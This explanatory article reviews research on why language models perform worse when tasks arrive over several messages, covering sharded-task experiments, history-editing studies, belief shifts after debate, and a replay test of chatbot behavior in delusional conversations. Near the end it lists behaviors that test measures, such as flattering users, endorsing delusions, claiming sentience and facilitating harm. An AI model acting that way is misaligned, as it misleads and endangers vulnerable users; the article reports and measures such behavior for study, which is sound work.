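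A language model cut each instruction into pieces and reworded them as things a user might type. The first piece states the overall goal, and each of the others adds one detail. To check that no information was lost, the researchers ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times with all the pieces in one message, and ten times with those pieces shuffled. They kept an instruction only if both reworded versions scored at least 80% as high as the original. Then they reviewed every instruction by hand.

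In a split conversation, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the whole instruction and reveals at most one new piece per message, choosing the piece that best fits the model's last reply. If the model asks a question, GPT-4o-mini can answer with the relevant piece. Other components detect and grade each attempted answer. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, and the best attempt counts. This rule favors split conversations, because a model that gets the whole task in one message has only one attempt. The researchers read a sample of the conversations and judged about 98% of them valid.

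One of the math problems asks for the total calories in the 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins that Andrew made. A regular cinnamon roll has 600 calories, a regular muffin has 450, and each mini version has a third as many. The right answer is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000 calories.

The split version has six pieces, and the first asks for the total without giving any numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, invented four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and estimated their calories. When the user mentioned the cinnamon rolls, the model added them to its list and guessed 85 calories each. By the fifth message it had the right figure for the rolls, 40,000, and by the sixth it had the right figure for the muffins, 45,000. It then gave 45,000 as its answer instead of adding the two figures.

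### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Each model attempted every instruction ten times in each of the main conditions. From the ten scores, Laban and colleagues calculated three measures:

- **Average performance (P)** is the mean score.
- **Aptitude (A)** is the 90th percentile, or roughly how well the model does on a good run.
- **Unreliability (U)** is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

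They then averaged each measure over the instructions. Their own example has ten instructions with ten runs each, where a pass scores 100 and a failure 0:

| | Results | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | Nine instructions always pass, one always fails | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Several messages, lower aptitude | Six always pass, four always fail | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Several messages, lower reliability | Nine pass six or seven times out of ten, one always fails | 60 | 90 | 90 |

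The average falls by 30 points whether aptitude or reliability drops. If aptitude drops, the model can no longer do three of the tasks, whereas if reliability drops, it can still do them all, but a user can't rely on it to do so each time.

The real results were closer to the second pattern. When the task was split over several messages, aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart on average.

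However, the measures exaggerate this contrast. When percentiles are calculated in the usual way, a model that passes an instruction in two of ten runs has an aptitude of 100, the same as a model that passes every time, but its unreliability is 100 instead of 0. A fall from ten passes to two would therefore count entirely as lost reliability. The small drop in aptitude means that models could usually still succeed on a good run, but good runs may have become much rarer.

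Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not make split conversations reliable. With the whole task in one message, setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. In split conversations, unreliability fell only from 41 points to about 30, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. A model's output still varies slightly at temperature zero, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

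### What the 39% measures

The 39% is an average relative loss. For each model and task, the researchers divided the score from split conversations by the score from single messages, and these ratios averaged 61%. Each ratio counts equally, so a small point drop on a low-scoring task can affect the average more than a larger drop on a high-scoring one. GPT-4.1's math score fell 21 points, from 91.7 to 70.7, a loss of 23%. Its summary score fell 13 points, from 26.5 to 13.3, a loss of 50%.

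The paper's introduction also describes a fall from 90% to 65%. That is a relative loss of 28%, so it can't be the 39% figure expressed another way. It doesn't match the averages over all six tasks either, which work out to about 66 points for one message and 40 for several. The figures are closest to strong models' results on the four tasks graded as right or wrong, where GPT-4.1 averaged 94 for one message and 63 for several.

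All 15 models did worse when the task came in pieces, and strong models declined about as much as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 36% and Llama-3.1-8B's by 38%. The overall ranking changed less than the scores, and the top four models were the same in both conditions. But the order of two models reversed on the task of calling software functions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 95.0 when the task came in one message, but they scored 36.3 and 71.0 when it came in pieces. A developer who chose between them using a single-message test would have picked the much weaker model for conversations like these.

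### What the controls rule out

Laban and colleagues used three controls to narrow down the cause. These are the average scores of two models on the four right-or-wrong tasks:

| Condition | What the user sends | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
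| Snowball | One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap | One piece per message, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Giving all the pieces as a list in one message tests whether the rewording caused the loss in scores. Across all 15 models, scores were 95.1% of the originals, so rewording explains little of the loss. The figure is high partly because the researchers had already discarded instructions that did badly in this form.

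Repeating every earlier piece of the task in each new message tests whether models do worse because they forget what the user said. The repetition recovered about 18% of the performance GPT-4o lost when the task was split over several messages, and 31% of what GPT-4o-mini lost, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

In the final recap, the model receives the complete task in the latest message, along with notice that its earlier answers were wrong and another attempt. Even so, GPT-4o recovered only about half of its loss and stayed 16 points below its score with the original instruction. The main remaining difference from the list condition is the earlier conversation, so that conversation must be lowering the score.

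Input length is an unlikely cause, because most tasks took fewer than 8,000 tokens. Telling GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask questions raised its average score by only one point.

### Results on newer models

The 15 models included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest available in spring 2025. Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than the change from 39% to 33% suggests, because the article describes a comparison with the list of pieces in one message, and the older models lost about 36% against that baseline.

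Other results on newer models vary widely. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on the four right-or-wrong tasks. When they spread each task over several messages instead of giving it in one, the model's average score fell from about 91 to 48.5, and its Python score fell by more than half. The score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.7 to 60.8. The researchers revealed the pieces of each task in a logical order, so a confusing order does not explain the drops.

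*TurnWise* (2026), which compares each model with its own single-message performance, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns. But studies that reuse the split tasks to test remedies can't always provide an updated figure to replace the 39%. For example, *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini mainly on cases that had often failed before, and warns that its scores don't estimate the model's general accuracy.

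*ToolTurns* (2026) tests agents that use software tools, including more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups, while GPT-5.4-mini started at 57.6% and lost only 2.1 points. Most of each model's loss came at the first follow-up. These drops don't measure how much conversation itself lowers scores, because the follow-ups differ from the opening requests. The LLM judge also doesn't receive the tool results from earlier requests, so it may mark down a reply that correctly reuses them.

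### Missing information or extra turns

Splitting a task over several messages adds turns and also withholds information at first. Laban and colleagues separated these two effects with a translation task. At each turn the user supplied two more German sentences and asked for an English version of everything so far, so the model could translate each sentence correctly as soon as it arrived. GPT-4o scored 40.9 over several turns and 35.9 with the whole text at once, while GPT-4o-mini scored nearly the same both ways. So several turns did no harm when the model never had to guess, at least by a measure that mostly compares short runs of words.

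*CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, found a similar result for strong models. It adds instructions over three turns, and the model must keep following the earlier ones. At each turn, the model has every instruction it needs for that reply. Gemini models still scored 95% to 96% at the third turn, but Qwen3-235B fell from 92% to 68%. Following more instructions at once is also harder, so the extra turns may not have caused Qwen's drop.

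When information is missing, two turns are enough to make models less reliable. Laban and colleagues took 31 complex instructions and made versions with one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 to 45 with two pieces, then stayed between 53 and 65 with three or more. They conclude that the number of pieces makes little difference once there are at least two. That fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o, whose unreliability kept growing.

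Together, the results suggest that missing information starts the problem and the conversation then makes it hard to undo. Extra turns alone do little harm to a strong model that can complete each step as it arrives.

### The dispute over the cause

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to models answering too early and then building on their own wrong answers. On the code and math tasks, models averaged 30.9 points when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they made it in the last fifth. Answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even correct programs were 27% longer than those from single messages, which suggests that models kept parts of earlier guesses. But the researchers did not control when a model first answered, so differences between the problems may explain part of the gap in scores.

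Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer. Write C for the conversation so far, I for what the user wants and R for the reply. They split the probability of a reply into two factors:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The sum is over everything the user might want. P(R | I) describes how the model carries out a request it has understood, and P(I | C) describes how it works out the request from the conversation. The paper argues that P(R | I) stays roughly constant in a long conversation while P(I | C) gets worse. When details are missing, the model guesses what an average user would want, because its training rewards helpful answers over evasive ones. The simulated user then gives the next detail without objecting, and the model treats this as approval of its guess.

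On this view, a larger model would only get better at guessing what the average user wants. As evidence, Liu and colleagues cite a relative loss of about 60% in all the models that Laban and colleagues tested. The 60% figure appears to be the share of their scores that the models kept. The loss was about 39%, although it varied little with a model's strength.

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation by putting another model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules drawn from earlier failures and successes. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5 to 72.6, and the other two models gained 20 and 21 points. A memory tool that retrieves facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5, and a summary raised it to 54.7.

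This is good evidence that remembering facts isn't enough, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because both explanations predict that the mediator would help. The mediator gives the assistant a clearer request and also removes the assistant's earlier replies from its input. One of the mediator's sample rules is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses.

The recap control better separates the effects of unclear requests and earlier replies, because it makes the request clear but leaves the replies in place. It recovered about half of the loss in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so both factors seem to matter, at least for those models. Editing the earlier replies, as Li and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

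### Systems that look up documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. For these assistants, splitting a question across several messages can change both what the search finds and how the model uses it. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split 750 questions that require combining several facts. They tested ten models with seven retrieval methods and with no retrieval, in 1.5 million simulated conversations.

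Scores, which measure word overlap with the right answer, fell by an average of 5.1 points (11.7%) when the search used all of the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. When it used all of them, unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

The list of pieces in one message lets Handa and Azad divide the loss into the effect of rewording and the effect of spreading the pieces over turns. A negative number means that scores improved:

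| Retrieval method | Score with full question | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading over turns | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| None | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Across all seven methods, rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and spreading the pieces over several turns raised them by about 0.6. Each turn added another search, which could find a document that an earlier one had missed, and this offset part of the harm from splitting the question across turns. When the searches for both the full and split versions of a question found all the supporting documents, the split version still scored 11.6 points lower.

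HippoRAG lost less from rewording, probably because it uses a language model to pick out names from the question before it searches. A developer who saw only the total loss could easily fix the wrong part, because BM25 needs better search queries, while HippoRAG's larger problem arises after the rewording.

The drop in score also varied greatly between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both conditions but lost 5.4 points, while Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7. This variation is hard to reconcile with the claim that all models face the same unavoidable penalty, although Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled.

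### Real patients' follow-up questions

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) used real conversations between patients and physicians on the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. They gave five models the patients' questions in order and kept each model's own answers in its conversation history. GPT-4o compared every answer with the physician's and scored it 0, 50 or 100.

GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the first question, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3. These averages all come from the same 238 threads, so a different mix of patients can't explain the drop. Only 109 threads have a fourth question and only 40 have a sixth, so GPT-5's average of 61.4 on the fourth to sixth questions isn't good evidence that its answers stopped getting worse.

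No question appeared both at the start and later on, so the follow-up questions may just be harder. To test this, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the physicians' real ones. If the models' own mistakes were causing the drop, scores should have risen. Claude Haiku's score on the third question rose by 3.6 points, but GPT-5's fell from 59.0 to 50.0. The researchers conclude that most of the drop comes from harder questions.

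The test weakens the evidence that the models' own replies cause the problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the questions' difficulty. Physicians' answers averaged 62 words, compared with 386 for GPT-5's. After reading short answers, GPT-5 may have written shorter ones and left out warnings that the grading rule requires. Patients also wrote their follow-ups in response to the physician, so a follow-up may not fit when the answer before it is the model's own.

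Wrong answers tended to follow other wrong answers. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. An early mistake may have misled the model, but some patients may also have conditions that make every question in the thread difficult.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

The patients' questions were real, but most of the evidence in this section relies on simulated users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies had directly compared simulated and human users. Later results are mixed. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people, and the *DIAL* study described earlier was similarly favorable to its best simulator.

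Two studies from 2026 are more critical of simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the 165 tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulators also gave more positive feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing and found that their behavior differed greatly from that of real users. The simulators lacked some common human habits and had some that people did not.

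Like other changes in the inputs, a simulated user who is easier to work with can raise every agent's score without changing their ranking. But the split-task experiments measure the difference in scores between giving a task in one message and giving it over several, so the simulated user distorts their results if it makes that difference too large or too small.

Laban and colleagues think their simulation understates how much worse models do when a task is spread over several messages. The simulated user never changes its mind or gives up, and always supplies every detail by the end, while real conversations often go less smoothly. But the simulation could also overstate the difference, because a real person might tell the model in the pastry example to forget the croissant, and the simulated user rarely made corrections like that.

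People also reveal more at the start than the simulator does. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which people who had to pass on a complete question through a chat window gave all of it at once 34% of the time. If a third of users did the same and performance fell 39% for the rest, the average drop would be about 26%. Users who have to work out what they want as they go would probably give everything at once less often.

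## Experiments that edit the conversation history

Laban and colleagues' recap control showed that an earlier conversation can lower a score even when the latest message contains the whole task, but it did not show which part of the conversation is responsible. The cause could be the amount of text or what the text contains, such as the model's own mistakes, half-finished work, or documents and arguments that bear on the next question.

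Ordinary conversations can't separate these causes. In Munnangi and Savage's medical threads, for example, a run of wrong answers could come from an early mistake or from a difficult case. But an experimenter can rewrite one part of the history, keep the final question the same and have the model answer again. The question is equally hard both times, so its difficulty can't explain a difference in the answers.

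Suppose the office assistant passes 90% of a set of tasks when each one opens a conversation and 70% when each one is the tenth request. Its developers correct every mistake in the first nine replies and run the tenth request again, and the assistant passes 82%. The mistakes then account for 12 of the 20 percentage points lost, and the other eight come from something the corrections left in place, such as the conversation's length. This reasoning works only if the corrections changed nothing else, which is hard to arrange.

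### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues made this comparison with a task that has one right answer at every turn. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word and has to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −12, the right reply is 28. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one mistake doesn't make every later turn an error.

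Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

To find the cause, the researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, in its usual format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was right, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, and this drop is the effect of length. When they planted more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, although the history was the same length. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. In this experiment, however, the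 model had not made the planted errors itself.

Larger models' performance declined less as conversations got longer. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they too got worse as the share of planted errors rose. One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which after a list full of mistakes is to make another.

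The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used their reasoning mode. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training rewards these models for getting the task right and because each turn starts without the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

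Simpler remedies helped less. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not remove the effect. Telling them to recheck earlier totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the context window and accuracy then fell sharply. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped Gemma3-12B, though this only works on tasks like a running sum, where the last total contains all the information needed to continue.

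Reasoning doesn't protect a model from every kind of bad history. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking still lost more than a third of its score in Liu and colleagues' split-task experiment. A model can recompute a sum from the user's words alone, but it can't check an early guess about what the user wants that way.

It is also uncertain how often self-conditioning occurs in real work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated logs of failed agent runs and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping simulation) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household tasks). They edited nothing in these runs, so an agent that kept repeating a mistake may simply have lacked the ability to do better.

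Agents' mistakes also change things outside the conversation. If the office assistant deletes the wrong column of a spreadsheet, correcting the transcript doesn't bring the column back. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-conditioning used planted histories without an environment. According to its title, cleaning the history does harm when the error is still there, so a test of an agent has to restore the files and databases as well as the text.

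### Adding text that has nothing to do with the task

The running-sum experiment varies the errors and holds the length fixed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) added irrelevant text and measured which abilities got worse. The model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, processes 400 records one at a time. For each record, it has to write the number of records received so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random string. If the code has appeared before, it has to report a duplicate instead. Serval graded each part separately and ran every main condition 20 times.

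With nothing added, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Then Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record. The input included only the current block, so at step 100 the typical input was about 14% longer than without the block. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, and on one of the two computers used, 63% of all lines had a wrong count. Errors in the codes and sums stayed rare, at 0.58% of applicable steps with the block and 0.77% without it. A test that only passed or failed whole lines would have shown a collapse, but not that most of it came from the counting.

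The amount of added text doesn't explain the damage. With a shorter block that listed the codes already seen, the first counting error came at a median of step 18, compared with step 114 for the longer irrelevant block. The same list cut errors in recognizing duplicates by about three quarters on one computer, so a developer who added it and tested only duplicate recognition would have recorded an improvement.

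In another experiment, Serval raised the count in one of the model's replies in the history by 10 after a run had passed step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it 20 steps later. When a line with the true count was added before every later message, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps. The edit barely changed the length of the history, so the errors came from its content. The model was partly following instructions, because the task required it to carry the previous count forward.

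The last experiment tested whether such a reminder also works when the irrelevant text keeps coming:

| Text before each record, over 200 steps | Runs with a counting error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (from the earlier runs) | 0 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block and a neutral line as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block and the true count | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the right count and four recovered but later went wrong again.

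These results cover one small model on an artificial task, and the reminder came from an experimenter who knew the right answer. They show that a modest addition to the input can break one ability and leave others nearly intact, but not how often this happens in products.

In Serval's runs without added text, the model made more errors with duplicates after step 200, partly because a code can only repeat from 300 records ago once there have been 300 records. At distances of 5 and 40 records, which occur both early and late, it missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. A score can therefore fall late in a session because the questions are harder, even if the model handles any given question as well as before.

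### Replacing every earlier reply

Histories made of numbers are easy to edit, but real replies contain drafts, guesses and explanations. Li and colleagues used the split tasks from Laban and colleagues' experiment, with 627 instructions and five models. They first measured how much each model lost when the user gave the task in pieces, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Loss compared with a single message |
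|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

These are absolute losses, so the loss of 0.137 isn't directly comparable to the 39% relative loss that Laban and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues also graded more strictly, scoring only the final answer, while Laban and colleagues counted the best attempt in the conversation. Grok 4.5 scored highest when the task came in a single message, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least when the task was split across several messages.

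When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with "Acknowledged", the model regenerated only the final answer. The average gain was 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss of 0.186 in the table. If the earlier replies were purely harmful and caused most of the loss, removing them should have recovered far more.

The average change was small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls and fell by 0.133 on code. Four of the models gained, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. On the tasks graded right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with, the net gain was only 108 of 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points.

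The contrast between function calls and code makes sense if earlier replies sometimes contain useful work. A model can write a function call from the user's messages alone, but an earlier reply about code may contain a nearly finished program. In *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user requests a website and then asks for changes over ten turns, and the current site exists only in the model's earlier replies. Models still damaged the code even though they had it available. With written instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet's final sites had lost about 23% of the features that worked when it first added them, compared with 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

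The placeholder itself may also lower some scores. A model with eight replies of "Acknowledged" in its history could imitate them and answer too briefly, which would lower scores most on tasks that need a long answer, such as writing code.

Replacing the replies also shortens the history, so Li and colleagues ran a length control. In 264 conversations, they compared replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" and with the same word repeated to match the original reply's word count. Scores rose by 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one. The benefit therefore came from removing the replies' content, although the comparison can't rule out a length effect of up to about 0.04 in either direction, and equal word counts don't guarantee equal token counts.

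### Finding the reply that matters

Li and colleagues edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations, and the model rewrote all of its later replies after each edit. On average, 31.5% of the edits in a conversation helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% hurt. At least one edit helped in 63.7% of the conversations. Among the conversations graded right or wrong, 48.4% had at least one edit that turned a failure into a success. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it would help.

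The 63.7% may overstate the effect of editing. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, and some would have gone better on a second attempt without any edit. Each conversation also had about six chances to improve. If an unedited rerun succeeded 10% of the time, six independent reruns would produce at least one success in 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% of conversations.

Li and colleagues used unedited replays as a comparison. For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they regenerated the later replies twice, once with a chosen earlier reply intact and once with "Acknowledged" in its place. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Of the 219 edits, 57 helped and 35 hurt. When the researchers replaced all the earlier replies in these conversations, the final answers scored 0.358 higher than answers regenerated from the unchanged history.

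So the earlier replies do affect the outcome, at least for Qwen3-14B in conversations that went badly. The control doesn't cover GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 or the other two models, so nobody knows how much of their 63.7% is due to chance. Chance plays some part, because when Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

### Leaving out replies in real conversations

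A split task makes the model combine everything the user has said, but many messages in real conversations stand alone. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* tests the same idea on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answered each message after the first with the full history and with several shorter ones. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better:

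| What the model received besides the new message | Quality compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | About as good or better for three of the four models |
| Only the previous exchange | About as good for three of the four models |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Somewhat worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

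According to the paper, the first two versions used about an eighth as much text as the full history. In one example, a user asked three questions about a training method. Given the full history, the model responded to the third question by mostly answering the second again, in 11,000 characters, but given summaries it answered the third in fewer than 4,000.

Whether the model's old replies helped depended on the new message. They made little difference for the roughly 36% of messages that were new, self-contained requests, and helped most with follow-ups. A model can't understand "The second one is not working" without the list of references the user is talking about. But a follow-up such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example" may contain enough instruction for the model to start again from the user's earlier request. Even on follow-ups, the answers GPT-5.2 wrote without its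 old replies won about 30% of the comparisons, and Qwen3-4B's won about 40%.

The old replies did harm when the model carried over something from them that no longer applied. For example, one user asked for code that used the UMAP method and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. An LLM judge found such carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14%), and these replies occurred in 39% of the conversations.

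To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated encyclopedia text or random code of the same length. The judge no longer found carry-over in any of the 96 cases tested. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the result was almost guaranteed. A model can't repeat a false claim from a reply that is no longer in its history. Some of the 96 answers would probably also have changed if the model had answered again with its history intact. The experiment does show that length alone doesn't cause this kind of error, but it doesn't measure how much better the new answers were.

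In the main comparison, the old replies came from the stored conversations. The researchers also ran a version in which each model had its own replies. GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model did better with the full history than with the placeholders when another model had written the replies, but worse when the replies were their own. The differences were small, and for the DeepSeek model they changed again when the judge read only the final answers and not the reasoning. Still, a developer could have reached opposite conclusions about whether these models should keep their old replies, depending on whether the test used stored conversations or the models' own replies.

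### What the model has read or argued about

A conversation history can also change the beliefs a model states. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. In one set of experiments, two models debated a moral dilemma or a request that might be unsafe. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political writer or researched the text online, then answered 51 questions about policies such as gun control by choosing between two opposing statements.

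After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 switched to the other statement on 54.7% of the questions, and on 72.7% when its opponent relied on facts and data. Claude 4 Sonnet switched less often, at 24.9% and 27.2% respectively. Reading had a smaller effect, changing 13.5% of GPT-5's answers and 27.2% of Grok 4's.

These percentages include every changed choice, so a shift from slightly in favor to slightly against counts as much as the reversal of a firm view. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5's answers moved by an average of 29 points after a debate. Geng and colleagues also built the debates around questions on which models from different companies tend to disagree, and many of these questions probably have closely balanced arguments on each side.

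A model may also give different answers when asked the same question twice. If it picks one statement 90% of the time and the other 10%, two independent answers will differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If it has no preference, they will differ half the time. The experiment has no control group that gets the same question again with nothing in between, so part of the 54.7% could be this random variation.

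The research condition is a partial check on how much answers change simply because a question is asked twice. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after researching the political texts online, so asking twice can't explain much of the 13.5% that changed after reading. Reading also tended to move answers toward the politics of the text, in both directions, which random variation wouldn't do. But the debates used other questions, on which GPT-5 may be less consistent, so this check doesn't apply to the 54.7% that changed after the debates.

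Even a real change of view isn't necessarily a fault, since we would want a model to change its mind after hearing a good argument. Some of GPT-5's changes may have been improvements. Claude 4 Sonnet often refused the unsafe requests and, according to Geng and colleagues, tended to persuade its opponent that they could be harmful. Nobody graded whether the arguments were sound, so the overall percentage combines good changes with bad ones.

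The best evidence of unwanted change comes from a test in which Geng and colleagues blanked out the relevant parts of three conservative texts. For each of ten of the policy questions, they removed up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to the question. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers, the same share as with the full texts. It therefore seems to have responded more to the texts' general outlook than to anything they said about the policy. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed only 6.7% of its answers, down from 16.7% with the full texts.

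Between the two answers, the model read the book and also had to write a summary that would "fully capture the spirit of the document". This sympathetic summary may have changed the second answer as much as the book did. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could keep the book in the history and delete the summary, then keep the summary and delete the book.

### What a test needs to record about the history

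In these experiments, the same model gave better or worse answers to the same final message depending on the earlier conversation. A score for turn 10 therefore means little unless the testers also keep the exact text the model received, after any trimming or summarizing. A transcript of what the user saw isn't enough, because Serval's model lost count after additions that such a transcript would not include.

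Testers should record who wrote the earlier replies and how many of them were wrong. Suppose two companies each report that the same support assistant passes on the tenth message in 75% of conversations. One company filled the history with nine correct replies written by a human agent, and the other let the assistant write its own. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first shows how well the assistant continues good work, while the second also includes its ability to recover from its own mistakes.

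The settings also matter, especially whether the model reasons before it answers and whether its earlier reasoning stays in the input. For an agent, the record has to include the state of its files and databases. The grading rule needs to specify whether the last answer or the best one counts, since a model that finds the right answer at turn 6 and abandons it at turn 8 passes only if the best answer counts.

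Finally, measuring an edit's effect requires an unedited rerun for comparison. Using the same conversations for both versions reduces the number needed for a precise estimate. Suppose the online shop tests 400 late messages, the assistant passes about 80% of them, and an edit changes the outcome for 15% of the messages, some for better and some for worse. The margin of error on the average effect is then about 1.96 × √(0.15 / 400), or 3.8 points. With a separate set of 400 messages for each version, it would be about 5.5 points.

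## Tests that replay real conversations at increasing length

Most of the edited histories in the previous section involved sums, code and other tasks with a right answer. Safety failures could depend even more on the history, because a chatbot that has agreed with a user for hundreds of messages has to change course to disagree. Researchers can't ethically lead real people into harmful conversations, but they can replay past ones and vary how much of the history the model receives.

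### How *DelusionEval* replays a transcript

*DelusionEval*, the replay test built from 18 people's transcripts of delusional spirals, covers 16 chatbot behaviors in five groups:

- **Sycophancy**, such as telling users that their ideas have grand significance.
- **Delusional behavior**, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient.
- **Relationship behavior**, such as expressing romantic interest in the user.
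- **Facilitating harm** to the user or to others.
- **Discouraging harm**, the only group in which a high score is good.

The researchers cut the transcripts into windows of up to 20 messages. For each user message in a window, the tested model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes one reply, which GPT-5.1 grades. At the fourth user message, for example, the model receives four user messages and the original chatbot's first three replies. At the fifth, the history includes the original chatbot's fourth reply instead of the tested model's own. A window with ten user messages therefore produces ten tests of a single reply. The score for a behavior is the share of replies that show it.

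### What more history changed

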